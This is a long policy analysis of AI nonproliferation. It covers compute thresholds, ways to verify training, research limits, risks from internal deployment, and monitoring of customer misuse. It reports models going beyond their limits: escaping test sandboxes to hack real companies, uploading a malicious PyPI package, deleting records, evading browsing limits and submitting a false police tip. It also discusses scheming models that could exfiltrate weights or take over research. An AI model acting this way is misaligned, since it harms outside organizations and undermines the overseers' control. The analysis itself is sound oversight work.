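| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence | Status |
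|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Pause, then a federal charter for developers | Bill, September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports | Law since 2024 |
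| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published information and incident reports | Law, signed in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Notification of the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers keep training larger models, so more models exceed it each year. Ansari writes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. Meanwhile, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

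Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should probably rise as the field grows if the law is meant to place extra duties on only the few leading developers, but it has to fall if the law is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. At a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could then produce it in two weeks. A training threshold also doesn't account for the capability a finished model gains from more computation during use.

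Legislatures may be too slow to make these adjustments. The bill that Biometric Update describes would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

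### Telling training from other work

A register shows where chips are but not what they are used for. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI services, so inspectors would need to distinguish data centers running existing models from those training new ones.

Ansari assesses the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods for monitoring computation, verifying claims about it or enforcing limits on it. Some are already available. For example, cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what connections, because they need this information for billing. Each company's records cover only its own machines, so a customer who uses several providers or owns chips is harder to track. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities would help, and Ansari thinks this would take some engineering but no fundamental research.

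Electricity meters give a rougher indication of training. Training keeps chips busy for long periods, so it draws a lot of power steadily. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. But climate or molecular simulations can produce a similar pattern, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training.

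Software can detect training better by combining several signals, including power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data that included records from an MIT supercomputer. This is encouraging for cloud companies with cooperative customers, but much weaker evidence that classifiers would work under a treaty, since nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to defeat them.

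Even if all users are honest, a classifier with 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs in a data center are training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs. It would flag 95 of the training runs, but also 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors could cope with this if they ignored jobs too small to approach the threshold and could easily check the rest.

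The 95% figure also concerns the difference between AI training and other kinds of computing, whereas MIRI's draft requires distinguishing training from inference. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on the cables between chips to do this. Training, as developers did it in 2025, required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did. Chips with only slow connections between them could therefore be used for inference but not for a large training run. Inspectors who can check the cables don't have to deduce what a program is doing from power use or network traffic.

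Reinforcement learning makes training harder to monitor. The model spends most of a run producing attempts at tasks, so many of the chips are doing inference, and an inspector would have to find out whether the results are used for training. A rule that treats inference as harmless would miss this part of the training process. Ordinary AI services also run large inference jobs, so treating every such job as suspect would burden them.

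### Inspecting facilities and making someone stop

Under the draft, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing before it began. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behavior.

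This last power matters because most of the draft concerns only the amount of computation, which reveals little about a model's goals. Checkpoints could reveal more if the technical body had the staff and computing power to compare early versions with later ones. But it would see checkpoints only of relatively small models, because larger training runs would be illegal.

Inspectors, cameras and sensors would also monitor declared facilities continuously, and inspectors might rerun some of the work to check the operator's description of it. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. Military and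 intelligence data centers would be a harder case, and the draft allows less intrusive methods there, at the risk that other countries will think the arrangement unfair.

Chips that could report their own use would reduce the need for inspectors. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering. Several research groups have proposed secure meters, including a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. None has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They think governments could fit existing chips with meters in one to two years, once the technology existed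 and governments knew where the chips were.

Overall, Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari also argues that secure meters don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use. This standard is sensible for a country that expects serious consequences if others catch it cheating, but it does little to restrain one that has decided to break the agreement openly.

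The draft relies on pressure from other states to deal with open violations. Members could buy AI chips from one another but countries outside the agreement could not, which would give those countries a reason to join. Members could then impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, might disrupt a project by other means. The draft doesn't require countries to destroy their chips or factories, although if they did, a violator could need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Scher and colleagues preferred to preserve the benefits of existing AI and accept that a violator could act faster.

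The nuclear comparison is less reassuring here. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Most people would still call the treaty a success. An agreement against superintelligence could not tolerate a similar record if a single violation could kill everyone, as its proponents believe. Someone who expects a smaller catastrophe could reasonably accept weaker verification, with a higher threshold and less intrusive inspections.

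### Research limits and the costs of a halt

Chip limits alone would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, because algorithms improve. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

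Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and include them reluctantly. They argue that without these restrictions, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually consumers' computers. They also worry about sudden advances, citing an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

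Research is also the hardest activity in the draft to verify, because an idea for a better algorithm requires no building or electricity. Inspectors would instead monitor people by interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in organizations whose projects come close to the forbidden subjects. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number may grow, and tracking researchers would miss AI systems that can do such research themselves.

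Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these controls would deny the world the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would also lose its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose commercial and military secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor data centers and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk of abuse is worse on the current course, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

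Supporters of a halt to training justify its drawbacks by the size of the danger, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Their argument depends on that estimate and on the assumption that a halt would greatly reduce the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or who expects tests and containment to work, would see a halt as giving up a great deal for a small gain in safety.

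A halt by one country would accomplish little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign the kind of agreement they propose, and suggested starting with smaller steps. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump again told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The same week, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

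The draft also depends on a judgment Scher and colleagues made in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and leave most use alone. That judgment now looks doubtful because, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If existing models can help design better ones, a halt would have to cover their use too, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

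### A ban defined by what a model can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause would limit computation, but its permanent prohibitions depend on capability. It would outlaw any system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early outline by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

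The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these include a system's capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors' outline calls the "corporate death penalty".

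The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Stan reports that developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system might do rather than for harm it has done. It also points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers, both of which are traits listed in the bill. By that description, the law would ban models already in use. Supporters might reply that this is the purpose of a precautionary ban, since a law that waited for harm could come too late. But Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has praised AI's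 potential in medicine, so the sponsors apparently don't intend to ban most of what people now use.

A ban based on a model's traits also takes effect later than one based on computation. A regulator can calculate the FLOP of a planned training run and refuse permission, but a developer usually learns what a model can do by testing it during or after training. By then the developer already possesses the prohibited system. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, so the law would have to specify how much uncertainty about a new model's abilities counts as recklessness.

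Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it. Reason notes that the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A definition would have to distinguish a model that writes code for an engineer from one that runs the research, but an inspector in the data center would see the same chips running in both cases.

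## Dangers inside the developer before public release

A training-compute threshold doesn't limit how much a developer runs a model after training ends, because that computation counts toward the total only if it trains the model further. Rules on what customers may do don't apply either, because there are no customers yet. For weeks or months, the developer's own rules may be the only ones that govern how its employees use the most capable model in the world.

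Governments could extend controls on chips or on access to cover the period before public release. Both would intrude on a company's private work, so the case for them depends on whether a model can do serious harm before outsiders can use it.

### Threats that don't need a public release

Safety tests for most products, such as crash tests for cars, protect users, so testing before sale is early enough. METR argues that AI is different because possessing a powerful model, or using it privately, can endanger people who never use it. METR prefers to compare AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before deployment.

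METR lists three dangers that arise before public release: theft of the model, catastrophic misuse by employees, and agents that pursue unintended goals. Such agents might sabotage research, copy their own weights out of the developer's systems, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them. A test just before public release can't prevent harm that employees or agents have already done during months of internal use.

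Misuse by employees gets less attention than misuse by strangers, but employees face fewer obstacles. A stranger who wants help with a cyberattack has to get past the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring, while an employee with access to a helpful-only version may only have to ask. Kwon and Casper add that someone with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harmful goals, deliberately or through badly written instructions.

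*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, describes two larger threats, one of which is loss of control. In this scenario, a company uses a scheming model to automate its AI research, and perhaps to replace some of its safety researchers, without knowing it is scheming. The model needs access to code and computing power for this work, so it can accumulate both without arousing suspicion. As it does more of the research, fewer people are in a position to notice that something is wrong.

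In the other scenario, the model may do exactly what the company wants. The first company to automate research moves further ahead of its competitors and may stop selling access to its best models to protect that lead. If progress then accelerates sharply inside the company, a few people could gain enormous economic and political power before governments know about it. The paper warns that this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

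A test for scheming would not help with the second scenario, because an obedient model would pass. Telling the government about the model would help more, but in the loss-of-control scenario the company doesn't know the most important fact to disclose. The paper therefore recommends that companies combine several measures. They would test for scheming before internal use, restrict which employees can use the most capable models, and set up a board and a technical team to oversee internal deployment. They would also give selected officials a system card before internal deployment and prepare emergency plans with governments.

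### How internal use differs from public use

An internal system can have fewer safeguards and more permissions than a public one, and it might call on other AI systems with little human involvement, according to Kwon and Casper. It may also have access to private data about the developer's users. Two copies of the same weights can therefore pose very different risks, and testing the public version may reveal little about the internal one.

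Combining AI systems makes oversight even harder. If one system can modify code that another depends on, inspecting each separately may miss a problem caused by the combination.

Outsiders also see much less of internal use than of public use. After release, customers complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it, even if the developer discloses little. Before release, regulators can't reliably find out which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Drug companies, by contrast, have to submit detailed trial plans and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

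Independent testers can help, but in AI they usually need the developer's permission. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A day after that report, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate a series of security incidents, with access to confidential records and staff. The terms are generous, but Anthropic could still refuse such access to other evaluators.

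### Models that entered real systems during tests

The incidents METR is investigating are among several in 2026 that show how a model can harm outsiders before its release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. Stronger isolation was the obvious missing control. Faster patching might also have helped, because the agents had identified a recently disclosed flaw in a machine beneath their test environment.

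Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins by Claude models at three organizations. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests that Anthropic runs before release, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake.

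Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September and considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognized that they were real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task.

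Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as the explanation for its behavior. Researchers later reran the model from points in the original record with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue. By contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers reran its test with added clues that it had no authorization, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the harm in that case.

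Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The filters on the public version, Claude Fable 5, would also have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, but developers turn such filters off for these tests to measure everything a model can do. Testing models earlier, as METR advises, can therefore itself cause harm, and an earlier test needs at least as much containment as a later one.

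The UK AISI encountered the same problem with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The evaluation was external, and the model ran without the public version's cybersecurity safeguards. The relevant control would have been to limit the connection to approved targets. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

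Meta has said that its models also broke into real systems during testing before release. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's models had done so too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Here too, isolation during tests would be the first control to consider. One company's carelessness does not adequately explain similar events at four leading developers.

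These intrusions were serious but far from catastrophic. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers such behavior unlikely unless someone has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, including records from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as severe. The worst known harm to outsiders at Anthropic therefore came from testing, rather than from training or employees' everyday use.

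### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Models have also taken unauthorized actions during tasks that did not involve attacking anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude on live websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

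One incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on public sale. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

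Holding back a model's release could not have prevented this, since the public could already use Haiku 4.5. Monitoring only the requests might not have worked either, because trying out tasks on webpages sounds harmless. The developer would have had to check the model's actions, let it practice on copies of websites, or require a person's approval before it submitted a form. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which is a blunter control.

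Most of the reported cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Anthropic had already seen this tendency in Claude Mythos Preview. In a risk report, the company called that model apparently its best aligned to date but noted that it sometimes took worrying actions to get past obstacles. Anthropic also said that people used the model more autonomously than any earlier one. A model that behaves better on average can still cause more trouble if its users give it more opportunities.

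These events led to some restraint, mostly voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and cybersecurity testing. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that after the October disclosures, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

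### Models that help build their successors

Developers have a strong reason to keep using models internally despite these risks, because the models speed up their research. A model can write the code for a training run, generate practice tasks, run experiments and analyze the results. Staff then use what they learn to train a better model, which takes over more of the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude" (quoted in Kwon and Casper). OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

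In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure may be off, but a small measurement error would not explain such a large rise.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much such a share matters. If a model did a fraction *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, then

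speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

A share of 26% would make research about 1.35 times as fast, 50% would double its speed, and 90% would make it ten times as fast. The formula leaves out the time and supervision Claude needs, the wait for chips to run experiments, and Claude's help with work that people lead, so it doesn't measure what is happening at Anthropic. But it shows why a rise from 80% to 90% could matter more than one from zero to 26%, as long as the remaining human work doesn't become slower.

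When a developer uses one model to help design the next, controls on training and controls on use become harder to separate. A regulator can count the FLOP in the new model's training run, but that count doesn't include the older model's help with the design. If the older model helped make training more efficient, the new model may be more capable and still stay below the compute threshold. Limiting internal use of models for research would slow this process, but it would also slow work on safety and useful applications.

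Developers already restrict outsiders' use of models for AI research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that weakened its help with some AI development work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and that users would not be told when they did. After criticism, Anthropic apologized for hiding the restriction and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that a less capable model would answer such requests and users would see the change. There may be good reasons to keep the ability to do this work from spreading, but restricting customers doesn't slow the developer's own research and can widen its lead, which is the problem *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns about in its second scenario.

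### What the law requires before release

Some laws already cover internal use, though not always clearly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. Three were in force or signed into law, and the fourth, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a federal bill.

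| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | What authorities receive | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | It appears to, when a developer puts a system into service for its own use. Systems built and used only for scientific research are exempt. | The developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. A detailed model report is due only when the model goes on the market. | The developer decides which changes require a new assessment. |
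| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Confidential risk summaries every quarter and incident reports within 15 days | The law doesn't define "extensively", a key term for internal use. Nobody independently checks the summaries, and developers don't have to register. |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 72 hours and registration by developers | It has the same undefined term and lack of independent checks, no whistleblower protection, and a scope limited to New York. |
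| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced September 2025 | Not enforceably, until the developer releases the system | Code, data and weights on request | Officials must already know which companies to ask. |

The most striking gap is in the federal bill, which directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, both of which could begin inside the developer. But enforcement starts only with external release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid internal use of the systems it covers. California and New York take a middle course, asking developers for information but not requiring them to get permission.

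A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. Anthropic found the January incident in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A law could partly address this problem by requiring developers to keep records of their models' actions and search them regularly.

Deciding when to assess an internal system is also difficult. A public product has versions that customers want kept reasonably stable, so a regulator can ask for a new assessment with each release, but developers can modify an internal system every day. Quarterly reports will miss some of these changes, while requiring an assessment after every adjustment would halt ordinary work. The sensible trigger is probably a change in what the system can do or is allowed to do, such as new access to the internet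 or to training code. Someone would still have to judge when a change is large enough to require an assessment.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer, which would avoid many of these questions. A law would apply to any company that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. It could impose duties on everything the company did with advanced AI, whether or not a particular model had crossed a threshold or reached the public. Governments already regulate banks and insurers similarly, because their risky products change quickly.

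Their case starts with the weaknesses of thresholds based on models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Counting the FLOP is also becoming harder. A regulator has to decide whether to include the computation that produced synthetic training data, failed parts of a run, and any learning that continues after release. If an older model designs a new one, the regulator must also decide whether the new model inherits the older model's legal status.

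Rules on particular uses can burden the many businesses that adopt AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules would address the most distinctive risks of frontier development. A rule on the developer itself could cover dangers that aren't tied to a single model, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems or leaking a secret training method. It would also apply from the start of training, when, they argue, a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine. In the United States it would cover only about five to ten firms.

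That small number helps regulators but is a weakness for nonproliferation. A law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss a smaller company that reached the same capability later and more cheaply, as well as anyone who stole it. Supporters can reply that the most advanced models will appear first at the largest companies, so regulators would learn about a new danger there before it spread. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to understand new risks, but less so if a single careless latecomer could cause a catastrophe.

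A spending limit, like a FLOP threshold, is a proxy. Companies might divide their work among subsidiaries or partners to stay below it, and a large company with harmless projects might exceed it. Lawmakers can reduce both problems by combining tests. SB 53 does this to some extent, since its additional duties depend on both a developer's revenue and the computation used to train its models.

The proposal also leaves open most of what a law would require. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address which companies it should cover, and their approach is compatible with anything from light disclosure duties to strict controls. They don't rule out some regulation of models and uses either. An inspector at a covered company would still need standards for deciding when a particular model was safe enough for employees to use or to be tested on the internet.

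Any such law would also have to cover people outside the developer's staff. An outside company built the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, and a government institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. A regulator could make such requirements compulsory for every developer it covers, but it would need separate authority over a government tester.

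## Misuse by outside users and the monitoring of access and queries

Most outsiders who can do harm with a model are its customers, and a popular model has millions of them. The developer can enforce rules on how they use it only while it handles every request, which it no longer does if the weights leak.

### Why regulate use

A capability that could help an attacker usually has many more harmless uses. Several countries once pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from Anthropic on how people had abused its Claude models, uses this example to explain why good and bad requests in biology are so hard to tell apart. A limit on training removes a model's good uses along with its bad ones, while a rule on use can at least be aimed at the bad ones.

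Most misuse also requires a person to do something outside the chat. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at each of these points, for example by screening orders to synthetic biology companies. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

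This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where a model can carry out most of the attack. In one theft that Anthropic investigated, AI agents did nearly all the work, and in about 34 hours the thieves took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations. A person still chose the target, but nobody had to buy materials, and there was little time to intervene between the request and the harm.

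Governments usually regulate products according to the harm they cause and punish the person who misuses a tool rather than everyone who makes or owns one. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. They think restrictions on AI companies similarly burden businesses that have harmed nobody and cut the public off from useful tools.

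Rules on use also matter to countries without large data centers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that much of the world has no effective control over training and can regulate only how companies offer AI to people within its borders.

Waiting for harm before acting is reasonable when a society can survive the first few accidents and learn from them. A society might not get that chance with a pandemic, so rules on use aimed at the worst biological risks have to prevent harm as well as punish it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can prevent such harm by restricting access. They expect competitors and open-weight models to match the leading capabilities within months, and would rather use that time to protect hospitals, power grids and other weakly defended systems. Someone who thinks those few months are valuable can accept most of their argument and still want developers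 to control who uses a model in the meantime.

### How one request passes through the controls

Suppose a customer asks a model to plan an experiment that would make an animal virus spread more easily. The customer might be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a weapon.

A developer can first check customers when they open an account. Ansari examined services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that all four link requests to an authenticated account. This is a weaker check than the identity check a bank must make, although Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances.

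A customer's account determines which models they can use and how heavily. Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those in its highest standard tier 4,000. A vetted laboratory may also get a version of the model with looser biology safeguards, while everyone else gets the public version.

A classifier, a program trained to recognize particular kinds of content, then examines the request, the answer or both. If it flags the experiment as prohibited, it can block the answer. The model may also refuse on its own. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other automated methods, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

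Some misuse is visible only across a whole conversation, so providers also keep records. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, while Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep no logs.

If the automated system flags a user, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for a more thorough investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

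The virus experiment might never be reported to the police under these criteria. Even a customer who wanted a weapon could be months from having one, so the danger would not be imminent. Criteria written for threats of violence are poorly suited to slow projects. Telling a security agency might be more useful than telling the local police, and other AI companies would want to know too, since the customer could try them next. Anthropic says it shares its findings with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

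### What monitoring has caught, and how late

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it for breaking its rules. Reviewers considered referring the account to the police but saw no credible and imminent planning. On February 10, 2026, the user killed two family members in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a local school, according to the German broadcaster DW.

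O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. Its monitoring had identified the right person early enough, and the failure was the decision not to refer the account to the police. A ban does little to stop someone who can act without the model, although nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

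*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September for not alerting the authorities. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. It also didn't say how many of the referrals proved justified. A company that faces lawsuits for staying silent has a reason to report more people, and it bears little of the harm when the police visit someone who poses no threat.

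In another case, the model contributed directly to a weapons program. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen was using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned within hours to ask Claude what went wrong, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, so it could keep using that software after the ban.

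Anthropic detected a case involving biology much sooner. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Such research can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. They banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the group's research.

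The classifier worked as Anthropic designed it to in that case, but the company could not keep the operator out. A ban applies to an account, so it keeps someone out only as long as the company can recognize them when they open another. Similarly, criminals who had stolen a business's access key used Claude through it for about three weeks, while their activity was linked to an apparently legitimate customer.

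Customers can also spread a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This is normal when both models belong to the same company. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing it covertly with Claude, in more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and resumed soon after Anthropic banned a large group of accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, but if its account is right, a rival obtained some of Claude's capabilities without stealing its weights, and without its safeguards, which don't carry over to the new model. Nonproliferation monitoring therefore has to detect copying as well as dangerous questions.

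These cases come from the companies' own investigations, so they don't show how much misuse the companies missed. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only the bans it could analyze in detail. Each company also sees only part of what a determined group does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that such groups may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation.

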